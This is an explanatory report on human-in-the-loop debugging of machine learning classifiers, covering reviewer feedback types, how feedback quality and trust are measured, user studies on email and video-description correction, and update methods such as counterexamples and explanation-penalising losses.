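# Interactive debugging of machine learning models by people: what feedback they give and how it depends on the model's accuracy

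## What is interactive debugging, and how is people's feedback judged?

Interactive debugging is a way for a person to repair a machine learning model by checking its outputs. The person, whom this report calls the reviewer, confirms the right outputs and corrects the wrong ones, and a program uses those answers to change the model. The reviewer need not be a programmer. A doctor can review a model that sorts medical records, and an office worker can review the one that files her email. Most research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input, such as an email or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories.

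Suppose an email sorter has two categories, work and personal. Its developers start with a few hundred messages that people have already labelled, and train the model by adjusting it until its labels match those as often as possible. A simple sorter counts words. If "deadline" appears far more often in work mail than in personal mail, the word gets a large weight towards "work", and the label of a new message depends on the combined weights of its words. The developers then test the sorter on messages that weren't used in training. If it labels 80 out of 100 correctly, its accuracy is 80 percent. Debugging studies usually use a narrower figure, the share of the items shown to the reviewer that the model got right. The two figures can differ because reviewers seldom see a random sample.

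A model can have bugs even if its code has no errors. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on text models, defines a bug as any contamination in training or prediction that makes a model give wrong outputs or learn associations that lead to errors. It uses "debugging" only for work that goes on to fix or mitigate the bug after finding it.

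### The loop

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) wrote the loop as an algorithm, which is easy to follow using the email sorter as an example.

1. The system fits a model to a small set of labelled messages.
2. It picks a message from a large pool of unlabelled ones and computes a label for it.
3. It computes an explanation of the label, for instance the few words that weighed most towards "work".
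4. The reviewer looks at the message, the label and the highlighted words, and confirms or corrects them.
5. The system adds her answer to the training data and fits the model again.
6. It returns to step 2, and stops when the budget of questions runs out or the model is good enough.

Many systems gather feedback in batches. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that alternates between a debugging session, in which the reviewer works through a series of items, and an update step, in which the system uses all the feedback collected so far. A correction therefore has no visible effect until the next session begins. In the paper's own study, participants reviewed 40 images in a session.

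Systems also differ in who picks the items for feedback. In active learning, the best-known version, the program picks the items whose labels should improve the model most, often those it is least certain about. In EluciDebug, an email tool that Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) use as their introductory example in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learking*, the user decides which messages to give feedback on and continues until she is happy with the result. This choice affects what a reviewer comes to believe about the model. Teso and Kersting remark that an uncertain model is often wrong, so a reviewer who gets only the uncertain cases sees the model where it performs worst. Pesenti and colleagues cite an opposing argument by Popordanoska and others, that selection by the machine favours items that are easy to learn and may lead people to trust the model too much. Each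 argument probably holds for some selection rules and not for others.

Step 3 is optional, and plain active learning leaves it out. When there is an explanation, it is usually local, meaning it covers one output, like the highlighted words above. A global explanation describes the whole model. For the sorter, it could list the words with the most weight in each category.

### Two levels of feedback

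A reviewer gives instance-level feedback when she corrects the output for a single example, such as by changing a message's label from "work" to "personal". Feature-level feedback specifies which features, such as words or image regions, should count towards the output and which should not. Teso and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message from a colleague about baseball. If the user can only correct labels, she can mark the message as personal but can't directly control which words the system will use next time. EluciDebug lets her raise or lower a word's weight herself.

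The difference between the two levels is clearest when the label is right. Suppose that nearly all the personal mail in the training set came from one friend, who ends every second sentence with two exclamation marks. The sorter may learn to treat double exclamation marks as a sign of personal mail. It will then put her next message in the correct folder, and a reviewer who checks only labels will confirm it. The fault will go unnoticed until a colleague uses double exclamation marks in a message about a budget and the sorter files it as personal. The exclamation marks are a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. A third of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed used a real dataset with this problem, a collection of newsgroup posts in which some punctuation marks predict the topic only because of the posters'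 writing habits.

Teso and Kersting therefore ask the reviewer for feedback that depends on whether the label and the explanation are right. If both are right, she has nothing to do. If the label is wrong, she supplies the correct one; the explanation must then be faulty too, but their method does not require her to repair it. If the label is right and the explanation wrong, she marks the highlighted words that should not have counted. Formally, her correction is the set of all words $j$ that she considers irrelevant and that have a weight $w_j \neq 0$ in the explanation. She cannot add a word that the model missed, although EluciDebug allows this. Turning such a correction into a change in the model is a separate problem, which a later section covers.

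Feature-level feedback can be hard to interpret. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, point out that an expert who rejects an explanation may mean that the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason, whereas a novice may be judging only whether the explanation was helpful. Experiments in which people correct boxes on images, which supply much of the evidence in this field, are similarly ambiguous, because much the same hand movement can correct either the model's reason or its output. In the study by Pesenti and colleagues, every picture contains a face and the box marks the region that led the model to report one, so moving the box corrects the reason. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, also had people correct boxes around faces, but those boxes were the model's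 output, so a box on a dog or a face without a box was a detection error.

### Where the practice comes from

The idea goes back at least to *Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003), which proposed a cycle in which users train a classifier, view its classifications and correct them. Their tool, Crayons, was for building camera-based interfaces. The user painted over a few pixels to mark a class, looked at how the resulting classifier labelled the image, and painted more where it was wrong. (Dix and colleagues credit the name "interactive machine learning" to a different paper, about a system in which a person and a learning program built a decision tree together.) *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) treats the rules that software learns from its user as a program, since they determine what the computer will do with future inputs, and argues that the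 user needs a way to debug that program when it makes mistakes. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), the system explains each prediction to the user, who then explains any necessary corrections back to the system. The resulting tool, EluciDebug, worked with only one simple kind of word-counting classifier. Teso and Kersting then proposed explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct explanations as well as labels and the model can be nearly any classifier. They generated the explanations with LIME, a method that fits a small, readable model to the classifier's behaviour near a single input.

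### A reviewer's judgment as oversight

Anyone who runs such a loop relies on the reviewer to notice faults that the developers' own tests missed. The exclamation marks would not lower the sorter's accuracy in a test on the friend's mail, but a person who sees them highlighted can quickly spot the problem. This is an unusually direct form of oversight, since the reviewer's verdict goes straight into the model.

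Feedback is only as good as the reviewer's judgment. If she rejects a word that mattered, or accepts one that didn't, the update applies her mistake to every later message. Teso and colleagues warn that uninformed feedback can waste the reviewer's effort and damage the model. Theoretical work on active learning treats the person as an "oracle", a source of true labels, but Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, note that in practice people make mistakes.

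How often reviewers make mistakes depends heavily on the task, and researchers have mostly chosen easy ones. Of the 15 studies in the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 13 involved sorting single texts into categories, typically by topic or sentiment, and only two debugged a pretrained language model. One reason for choosing easy tasks is that lay participants can follow the explanations and give sensible feedback. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe some other text tasks, such as identifying a passage's author or detecting fake reviews, as unsuitable for this kind of debugging because lay people are generally bad at them. So nearly all the evidence comes from tasks that reviewers could have done without the model, which seriously limits what one can conclude about oversight in general.

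### Measuring the feedback

If the value of the loop depends on the reviewer, researchers need a way to score her feedback. Labels are simple to score. Feedback accuracy is the share of items on which her final label matches the known correct one, and agreement is the share on which it matches the model's, whether or not the model was right.

Boxes on an image call for something finer, since a box can be nearly right. Write $T$ for the true box around the face, $M$ for the model's box and $R$ for the box as the reviewer leaves it. Pesenti and colleagues use these definitions:

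$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{area}(R \cap T)}{\text{area}(T)} \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{\text{area}(R \cap M)}{\text{area}(M)}$$

The accuracy of the model's own box is likewise the area of $M \cap T$ divided by the area of $T$. All boxes on an image are the same size, and participants could move a box but not resize it. Otherwise, a box covering the whole image would get a perfect score.

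Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model's box is 75 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes overlap in a strip 25 pixels wide, so the model's accuracy on this image is 2,500 / 10,000 = 0.25. The reviewer drags the box left but stops 10 pixels short of the true position. Her box now covers 9,000 of the true box's 10,000 pixels, a feedback accuracy of 0.90, and shares 3,500 pixels with the model's box, an agreement of 0.35. If she had pressed "confirm" instead, her feedback accuracy would have been 0.25 and her agreement 1. A reviewer who noticed the error but mistook a blurred lamp in the far corner for the face would score 0 on both, so low agreement with a wrong model doesn't prove that the feedback is good.

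When the model's box is exactly right, $M$ and $T$ are the same box, so the two measures are equal. Agreement can therefore show undue deference only on items the model got wrong.

Averages over a whole session need similar care. In the first experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, the model placed 24 of 40 boxes correctly, 8 with a quarter of the area overlapping and 8 with no overlap. A participant who confirmed every box without looking would have had an average feedback accuracy of (24 + 8 × 0.25) / 40 = 0.65. For some participants, the model was right 80 percent of the time in one half of the session and 40 percent in the other. Confirming every box would have given them a score of about 0.83 in the more accurate half and 0.48 in the other. Feedback accuracy can thus rise with model accuracy even when the reviewer contributes nothing, so a figure like 0.76 is hard to interpret without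 knowing the score for confirming everything.

Neither measure shows whether the feedback improved the model. The change in model accuracy shows this. It is accuracy after the update minus accuracy before it, measured on the same items, preferably ones the reviewer never saw. If the sorter labels 80 of 100 messages correctly before the update and 86 of the same messages correctly after it, the change is 6 percentage points. The change is negative if accuracy falls.

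The remaining measures concern the reviewer's opinion of the model. Perceived accuracy is the reviewer's estimate of how often the model is right. Honeycutt and colleagues asked for this estimate as a percentage after each round of 30 images and subtracted the model's true accuracy from it. An estimate of 70 percent for a model that is right 80 percent of the time therefore counts as an error of minus 10 points. To measure self-reported trust, they had participants rate on a seven-point scale whether the system performs reliably, whether its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and whether it is easy to follow what it does. Pesenti and colleagues averaged four such ratings into a single index of perceived accuracy and trust, so the two can't be separated in a given score. For one of the items, participants rated whether the model's outputs are "very predictable", and a model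 that is wrong in the same way every time could be rated fairly highly on that.

These numbers won't necessarily all move together. If a system makes poor use of a reviewer's excellent corrections, feedback accuracy is high but the model does not improve. Agreement goes up when the model gets better, even if the reviewer judges every item on its merits and trusts the model no more than before. Perceived accuracy can change when true accuracy doesn't, as it did from round to round in the 2026 experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, where true accuracy stayed at 80 percent. What people report about themselves also often differs from what they do, so Pesenti and colleagues give more weight to where participants put the box than to the questionnaire. A study that reports only trust, or only agreement, therefore doesn't establish whether the debugging worked.

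### Simulated updates

In many of these experiments, the participants' feedback doesn't change the model. They correct its outputs, wait while it supposedly learns, and go on to a second round whose outputs the researchers had fixed in advance.

Honeycutt and colleagues set the pattern in 2020. They made up a face detector's outputs by hand for three rounds of 30 images. Participants in the feedback groups corrected the detector's boxes, then waited 45 seconds after each round while the system supposedly took their corrections into account. Depending on the group, the detector's accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent, fell in the same steps, or stayed at 80. Every group saw 18 errors in 90 images, and only the timing differed. Pesenti and colleagues shortened the wait to five seconds and told participants that the update drew on feedback from many users. In their two-session experiment,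 the second session was identical for everyone, so any difference between the groups' behaviour in it had to come from what they had seen in the first. For their 2026 text experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues trained an actual classifier, sabotaged it by reversing the weights of three words ("hardware", "instruction" and "architecture"), and simulated only its learning from feedback.

The deception avoids a confound. If the model really updated, people who gave good feedback would end up with a better model than people who gave poor feedback or none. If they then trusted it more, the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the experience of correcting the model or the model's better performance. Real updates would also expose each participant to different outputs and errors. Using predetermined outputs removes both problems and lets the researchers choose the model's accuracy exactly.

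Telling participants about an update works only if they believe it. Honeycutt and colleagues checked this in their image experiment by asking those who had heard about an update to rate the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" from 1 to 7. The mean was 4.71, with a standard deviation of 1.56. They take this to confirm that participants believed in the update on average. The evidence is rather thin, because the midpoint of the scale is 4 and, with a spread that wide, many people must have been neutral or doubtful. The wording is also ambiguous, since someone could believe that the system used their feedback but used it badly.

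A simulated update cannot show whether the corrections would have repaired anything, because the participant who placed every box perfectly and the one who confirmed them all get the same "improved" model. It also cannot show how people respond when their own correction changes the model, for example when exclamation marks they struck out no longer count. The problem is worse where accuracy stays constant, because to participants the system looks just like a real one that ignores their feedback. Teso and colleagues list always honouring feedback among the principles of the field, since users who find theirs disregarded may stop giving it. Some of the behaviour these experiments record may be a reaction to feedback seeming to have no effect.

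Honeycutt and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that their model was not updated in response to feedback. They also note that participants had to give feedback on every item, whereas in most real systems it is optional. But in the studies they discuss where the model did update, the effect of giving feedback often cannot be separated from the effect of using the better system that results.

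## What do people tell a model when they may correct it as they like?

If a tool only lets a reviewer change a label or move a box, researchers can measure how well she does that, but they can't learn what else she would have told the model. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) therefore gave people printed emails and pens and let them suggest anything they liked.

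The 13 participants were students who used computers but had no background in computer science. They worked on 122 messages from one employee of Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail is publicly available. The employee had filed the messages in four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Each participant read 40 filed messages to become familiar with the folders, then spent three 15-minute blocks on new ones, thinking aloud while the researchers filmed them. For each message, participants saw the folder a classifier had chosen and an explanation of the choice. They changed the folder if they thought it was wrong and gave any advice that might improve the predictions.

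The folders came from two classifiers. Ripper, which learns if-then rules, matched the employee's own filing on 75 percent of the messages. Naive Bayes, which adds up a weight for each word much like the email sorter in the previous section, matched it on 60 percent. The explanations came in three styles, one per block:

- A rule-based explanation showed the Ripper rule that applied, for instance that mail from a certain sender goes to Resume.
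- A keyword explanation listed up to five words that counted most towards the folder and up to five that counted most against it.
- A similarity explanation showed a training message that resembled the new one and highlighted the important words they shared.

Participants found the rules easiest to understand. None of them commented positively on the list of words that counted against a folder, and only 4 of the 13 could predict where the similarity version would file a new message.

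### The kinds of feedback

The researchers collected 331 suggestions and complaints and sorted them by the change each one would require.

| Change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in Enron News |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Treat different forms of a word as the same word |
| Change a word's weight | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
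| Combine words | 5% | Count a first and last name together |
| Use relations beyond the message's text | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 16% | Remove the default rule |

They also recorded what knowledge a program would need to act on each suggestion. For 30 percent, knowledge of English was enough. Another 36 percent relied on common sense, such as the idea that "qualifications" is a likely word in mail about job applications. For 15 percent, the program would have needed facts about Enron, such as that Ken Lay was its chief executive. Most of the rest were too vague to classify.

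These shares probably depend a good deal on what participants saw. Keyword explanations prompted 69 percent of the suggestions about weights, and similarity explanations prompted 63 percent of those about combining words. In 2010, Kulesza and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different task and began without any explanations. Nine students checked labels on transcripts of people debugging spreadsheets. They were told that a computer had assigned the labels, but a researcher had assigned them by hand and then changed 30 percent at random. These students talked more about combinations of words than about single words, and often discussed whole segments of the transcript. They referred to relationships between words or segments 44 times and chose a label by ruling out the others 34 times. The two studies counted comments differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but a list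 of single words may well encourage people to comment on single words.

People may also criticize an explanation for a flaw that the model itself doesn't have. One participant in the email study objected that "points" was the only keyword highlighted in a similarity explanation. The classifier had used every word in the message, but the display showed only the shared words with the highest weights, so changing the classifier in response would have been a mistake.

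The participants disagreed with the classifier about the right folder for 28 percent of messages. Judged by the employee's own filing, they were right on 22 percent of messages and wrong on 6 percent, so about one in five of their corrections replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On a further 22 percent, both the participant and the classifier disagreed with the employee. These figures imply that the classifiers were right on about 56 percent of the reviewed messages and the participants on about 72 percent. Some of the apparent errors may reflect the employee's private habits or misfiling, since strangers can't know why someone puts a message in a particular folder.

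Stumpf and colleagues also found that the classifier's accuracy didn't predict how willing participants were to give feedback or how accurate their feedback was. With rule-based explanations, though, some participants worked through fewer messages when the classifier was right more often. The researchers suggest that an occasional flaw is harder to spot when most of the output is right, and that at some point people may decide further corrections aren't worth the effort. The study had only 13 participants, so this evidence is tentative.

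### How much of the feedback was usable?

Stumpf and colleagues estimated that their two classifiers could readily use 27 percent of the suggestions. These suggestions were to change, reweight or combine words, and they required only a knowledge of English, which a program could get from large text collections or online dictionaries. Another 24 percent proposed the same kinds of change but also required common sense about topics. The rest, nearly half, required new research. For example, a classifier has to look at more than one message at a time to file a reply with the message it answers, and standard email classifiers didn't do this.

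The estimate concerned only whether an algorithm could take in the advice. To test whether the advice would help, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, fed the participants' advice about words and weights into naive Bayes. They trained the classifier on 50 messages, added the feedback on up to 11 more, and tested it on 371 messages that no participant had seen. To have enough mail for the test, they used only two folders, Personal and Enron News. The baseline classifier learned from the participants' corrected folders but ignored their reasons.

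Their first method turned the advice into constraints. It deleted any word a participant had rejected and made the words she favoured count more towards her chosen folder. Average accuracy was below the baseline, by 5 percent with feedback on keyword explanations and by about 3 percent with feedback on similarity explanations. One reason was that participants often proposed obvious words, such as "enron" for Enron News, which the classifier had already learned. They also sometimes adjusted so few words that the predictions hardly changed, and some constraints forced the classifier into worse settings than it would have found from the data.

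The other method, user co-training, built a second, simple classifier from the participant's chosen words, which filed each message in the folder with the most matching words. The program then used this classifier together with naive Bayes to label unsorted messages, and added the most confident results to the training data. Accuracy beat the baseline for 11 of 13 participants with keyword feedback, which was statistically significant, and for 7 of 12 with similarity feedback, which was not. The largest gains came where folder corrections alone had left the classifier below 50 percent accuracy. That is low, because filing every message under Personal would have scored 76 percent (283 of the 371 test messages).

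The same advice lowered accuracy when the program applied it closely and mostly raised accuracy when the program balanced it against other evidence. But people dislike having their advice only partly applied. Users of a 2008 prototype that used co-training grew frustrated because the program did not seem to do what they told it to.

### What gets in the way of a correction

The next tool from this research group obeyed its users almost exactly. Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, built an email program that answered nine questions about its own filing:

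- Four were about a message's folder: why it will go to Personal, why it won't go to Bankruptcy, why the program is undecided, and why the user can't make it go to Systems.
- Three were about changes: why this message turned red (the sign of a changed prediction), why so many did, and why the user's recent changes didn't affect this one.
- Two were about words: why "banking" matters to the Bankruptcy folder, and why the program doesn't show all the important words.

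Every answer included text, and three also included a chart with a bar for each word. The position of a bar showed $P(W_i = \text{true} \mid F = f)$, the probability that a message in folder $f$ contains word $i$. The user could drag the bar up towards "Required" or down towards "Forbidden". The program then set the probability very close to the chosen value, recalculated its predictions for the whole inbox and used red to mark the ones that had changed.

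Twenty-two students with no computer science background tried it in 11 pairs, so that they would talk about what they were doing. Each pair had 40 minutes to file 50 messages into five folders in a way that would also improve later filing. The researchers counted each recorded remark that revealed one of five kinds of difficulty, adapted from earlier research on novice programmers.

| Barrier | What the user doesn't know | Share |
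|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which word or message to change | 41% |
| Coordination | How a change affects other predictions | 29% |
| Design | Whether or how to give feedback | 14% |
| Use | Which way, and how far, to move a bar | 13% |
| Understanding | Why the program responded as it did | 3% |

Pairs met an average of 29 barriers per session (range 7 to 66) and filed only about 16 messages. Barriers were as common at the end of a session as at the beginning, so practice didn't help much within 40 minutes. Novice programmers in the earlier research had mostly struggled to use their tools and interpret the results. Here people could use their only tool, the bar, but had trouble because there were thousands of bars.

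Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) analysed the same sessions in more detail in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*. After a selection barrier, pairs went on to identify a specific cause 40 percent of the time, but 19 percent of the time they immediately met another selection barrier. One pair considered "interview", "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn and found an objection to each. Of the information participants asked for, 42 percent was practical advice on which word to change, by how much, and what would happen if they did. The program offered no question that asked for this advice. Its designers had left out questions beginning "How can…" because they expected the answers to the "why" questions to cover them.

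Coordination barriers often came from what the researchers call the popularity effect. Suppose a pair starts with the Systems mail and files many messages there. The classifier learns that folder well but has few examples of the others, so it sends much of the remaining inbox to Systems. Tweaking a word to get one personal message into the right folder can make this worse, because the classifier then fits the few examples in the smaller folder even more tightly. In some sessions, a few changes sent dozens of messages to the wrong folder.

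Pairs of women adjusted more words than pairs of men (106 different words against 62) but filed fewer messages per session (13 against about 20). They also met more barriers, although there were only 11 pairs in total and only the difference in selection barriers was statistically significant. Participants with less confidence in their ability met more barriers too. The number of barriers people voice therefore partly reflects how thoroughly they work and how they feel about the task, so it isn't a failure rate.

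The sessions don't show whether the participants' effort improved the classifier. Kulesza and colleagues explain that participants had to guess how strangers would have filed their own mail, so there was no fair standard for scoring the result. They report that in a later experiment on a less subjective task, people who labelled features got significantly more accurate results than people who labelled examples.

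Kulesza and colleagues ran a more direct test in their 2010 work, in which 74 people used a tool for labelling transcripts. Users could correct a label and highlight the words or phrases that justified it. Besides a basic version of the tool, there was one that added details of the model's rules, such as how many segments each rule affected, one that added details of its outputs, and one that added both. The output details were a pie chart of the model's confidence in each label and a bar that showed how often it was using each one. The researchers used the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, to compare a model that learned from labels and reasons with one that learned from labels alone.

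Only the version with output details led to a significant improvement. It averaged 18 percent, but individual results ranged from a loss of 33 percent to a gain of 204 percent. With the other versions, many of the participants' changes did more harm than good. Output details may have helped because participants could see the effects of their corrections, but the version with both sets of details also showed those effects, without a significant improvement. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that it had too much on the screen. The displays also had side effects. One participant used the pie chart to decide doubtful cases, and another said the bar made them want to make all the labels equally common.

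### Four ways to correct a video description

In a more recent study, *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues compared formats for giving feedback on descriptions of video. (A vision-language model takes in images or video together with text.) Participants checked one-sentence descriptions against short clips. The researchers presented the descriptions as AI-generated but had adapted them from an existing dataset and controlled the errors. Half the descriptions were right, a quarter had one error, 15 percent had two, and 10 percent were completely wrong.

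Each participant used one of four methods throughout: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, marking the wrong words and typing replacements, or writing free text. The analysis covers 136 people, mostly around 20 years old, after the researchers excluded 13 whose average score was below 60 percent. Participants had 30 minutes for up to 100 clips, which allowed an average of 18 seconds per clip for anyone who finished them all.

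To score the feedback, the researchers divided each description into components. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four: the person, the action, the object and the place. For a description with $n$ components, the quality score is

$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta(c_i)$$

where $\delta(c_i)$ is 1 if the reviewer handled component $c_i$ correctly, by keeping it, correcting it or removing it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the object is really a bag. A reviewer who fixes the object but also changes the floor to a bed scores 3/4. A yes/no answer scores only 1 or 0. Reviewers who typed corrections or free text could earn extra points for accurate details they added, so someone who fixed the object and added one such detail would score 5/4. The scale therefore rewards the amount of information as well as its accuracy, which favours free text.

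Yes/no answers were the quickest, followed by marking words. Typing replacements and writing free text took much longer, with no significant difference between those two over the whole session. (The researchers adjusted times for clip length and number of components.) Free text had the highest average quality. The other three methods did not differ significantly in quality, so people who typed replacements spent considerably more time than people who marked words, without a reliable gain in quality. This is probably because the hard part of both tasks is finding the wrong word, and typing the right one doesn't help a reviewer notice an error she has missed.

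Free text also lost its advantage as the session went on, which an average over a short session would have hidden. Its quality fell sharply in the last quarter, to below that of marking or replacing words, and participants became faster at it than those who typed replacements. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that with practice, writing a sentence may be more efficient than editing several separate words. Since quality fell at the same time, it seems more likely that people were tired or rushing and wrote less. Scores for the word-by-word methods may have held up better because these methods direct attention to each part of the sentence even when a reviewer is bored.

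The researchers then used the feedback to fine-tune two vision-language models to judge whether a description matches its clip. Free text and word-level corrections produced the most accurate models, but yes/no answers did reasonably well and took much less effort. This evidence is weak because there were only 10 test clips, so a single answer changes accuracy by 10 percentage points. The prompt also included the reviewer's feedback on the clip being tested, so a model could get some answers right by copying a "no" from the prompt, without learning anything that would help it judge unreviewed clips.

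### Only labels, or anything at all?

Much of what researchers say about free feedback comes from the email and transcript studies of 2007 to 2011. The 2010 transcript study again found that people give advice well beyond labels, and the later experiment on feature labelling supports the claim that such advice can work better than labels. The barrier percentages have less support, because the 2009 and 2011 papers describe the same 11 sessions. Shahriari and colleagues tested the balance between effort and quality with newer models, but they fixed the four feedback formats in advance. We therefore can't tell from their study whether people would still make the same kinds of suggestions or meet the same barriers.

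A system that accepts only labels discards every suggestion in the first table. This loss matters most when there are few labels, as in a new mailbox, because one remark about a word can replace many labelled examples. With thousands of labelled messages, a classifier would presumably find most of those words itself. Accepting only labels also limits the damage a reviewer can do, since a wrong label adds only one bad training example.

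A system that accepts any kind of feedback has to interpret it. Two researchers in the 2007 study needed several rounds of practice to reach 82 percent agreement on how to classify the suggestions. Current models can read a free-text comment directly, which the classifiers of 2007 could not, but it may still be unclear how widely the comment applies. One participant wanted a message in Enron News because it came from the company's chairman. That could be a remark about one announcement or a rule for all the chairman's mail, including a note to a friend about dinner. Before applying such a rule, a tool could show the user which other messages it would move, much like the preview that participants in the "why" study kept asking for.

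## How does a correction change the model, and when does it make the model worse?

When a reviewer corrects one message, she changes a classifier that will label thousands of others. How far her correction spreads depends on the update method. Of the 15 debugging methods that Teso and colleagues list, seven add a penalty to the training objective and five change the training data. Only EluciDebug lets the user set the model's parameters directly.

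### Retraining on the corrected items

The simplest method is to add the item, with its corrected label, to the training data and retrain the model. For example, a naive Bayes classifier that sorts mail into hockey and baseball estimates a word's probability in each category by dividing the word's count in that category's training mail by the total number of words there. (Most versions also add a small constant to every count, which this example omits.) If the training mail contains 2,000 words in each category, and "playoff" accounts for 8 of the hockey words and 4 of the baseball words, the estimated probability of "playoff" is 0.004 in hockey mail and 0.002 in baseball mail, a ratio of 2.

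A reviewer moves a 100-word message that contains "playoff" once from hockey to baseball. The baseball count becomes 5 in 2,100 words, and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.68. If the classifier had started with a hundred times as much mail, the same correction would have lowered the ratio only to 1.996. A single label can therefore noticeably change a model trained on little data, but its effect shrinks as the training data grows.

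The reviewer can't choose what the classifier learns from her correction. When she relabels a message as baseball, the classifier treats every word in it as a little more typical of baseball, including words that had nothing to do with the error. If she confirms a correct label that the classifier based on a spurious feature, like the double exclamation marks in the friend's mail, retraining on that message strengthens the feature.

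### Changing a word's weight

If she can change the word's probabilities herself, she decides which word the correction affects. Naive Bayes compares the two categories through the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{hockey}\mid\text{email})}{P(\text{baseball}\mid\text{email})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{hockey})}{P(\text{baseball})} + \sum_w n_w \ln\frac{P(w\mid\text{hockey})}{P(w\mid\text{baseball})}$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the email. The first term on the right reflects how common each category is, and each occurrence of a word adds the logarithm of that word's probability ratio. The model classifies the email as hockey if the total is positive and as baseball if it is negative.

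Suppose the reviewer raises the probability of "playoff" in hockey mail by 20 percent, to 0.0048, and lowers it in baseball mail by 20 percent, to 0.0016. The ratio goes from 2 to 3. If the program doesn't change the probabilities of other words, each occurrence of "playoff" now adds ln 3 to the log-odds of hockey instead of ln 2, an increase of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

For an email that contains the word once, this flips the label from baseball to hockey if the log-odds were between −0.41 and 0, meaning the classifier gave hockey a probability between 40 and 50 percent. The lower limit falls to about 31 percent if the word occurs twice and about 12 percent if it occurs five times. Emails outside these ranges keep their labels, and a reviewer who was trying to fix one may think the program ignored her correction.

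The change also affects every other email that contains the word, moving some hockey emails to the right folder and some baseball emails about playoffs to the wrong one. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the edit causes more errors than it fixes, because it sends all the emails with a 40 to 50 percent chance of being about hockey to the hockey folder, and more than half of them are about baseball. Naive Bayes probabilities are often inaccurate, so this is only a rough guide. The edit helps if she knows something about the word that isn't in the training data.

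Large edits are riskier still. Suppose a hockey email is still misclassified, with log-odds of −3, and contains "playoff" once. To move it to the hockey folder using that word alone, the reviewer has to raise the word's ratio from 2 to just over 40. That edit also moves every baseball email that contains the word and had log-odds above −3. Edits like this may have contributed to the sessions in the "why" study where a few changes sent dozens of messages to the wrong place.

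### Adding counterexamples

CAIPI, a method that Teso and Kersting (2019) present in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, also changes the model through its training data, but it lets the reviewer identify the feature at fault. It uses LIME to explain predictions and applies when the predicted label is right but the explanation is wrong.

1. The reviewer marks the parts of the explanation that shouldn't have counted, such as the double exclamation marks in a personal message.
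2. For each marked part, the program makes a few copies of the message and alters that part in each copy. It can insert a random value, or one from another message with the same label.
3. Every copy keeps the original's label.
4. The program adds the copies to the training data and fits the model again.

Why this works is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which scores an item by a weighted sum of its features. If two copies of an item differ only in feature $j$, which has the value $a$ in one and $b$ in the other, and the classifier gives both the same score, then $w_j a = w_j b$. Since $a$ and $b$ differ, the weight $w_j$ must be 0. Training doesn't force the scores to be exactly equal, so the copies push the weight towards 0 but may not bring it all the way. In a word-counting model, the copies also have the side effect of adding to the counts of all the other words in the message.

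Teso and Kersting tested the method on Fashion MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. They put a patch in a corner of each picture, and its shade depended on the class in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network trained without corrections relied on the patch and got 98 percent of the training images right but only 48 percent of the test images. One counterexample per training image raised test accuracy to 82 percent, and five raised it to 86 percent. No person took part, and the program altered the patch for every training image, which is equivalent to a reviewer marking tens of thousands of patches without a mistake.

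They also found that the model has to be able to use the correction. In another test, two rules fitted the training images equally well, and simulated corrections favoured one of them. A linear classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features hardly responded to the corrections, but a version that tends to use few features moved clearly towards the favoured rule.

### Penalising reliance on a feature

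Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the data as it is and change the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Their loss has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_n \log q_n}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2 \underbrace{\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{regularisation}}$$

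The "right answers" term is the usual one for a classifier. Here $q_n$ is the probability the model gives to the correct category of example $n$, and the term grows as that probability falls.

The "right reasons" term contains the reviewer's marks. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if she has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant in example $n$, and 0 if she hasn't. The feature's value is $x_{nd}$, and $s_n$ is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to all the categories. The derivative measures how much that sum would change if the feature changed slightly. Only marked features that still affect the output add to this penalty. The regularisation term keeps the model's parameters $\theta_i$ small. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the two penalties count.

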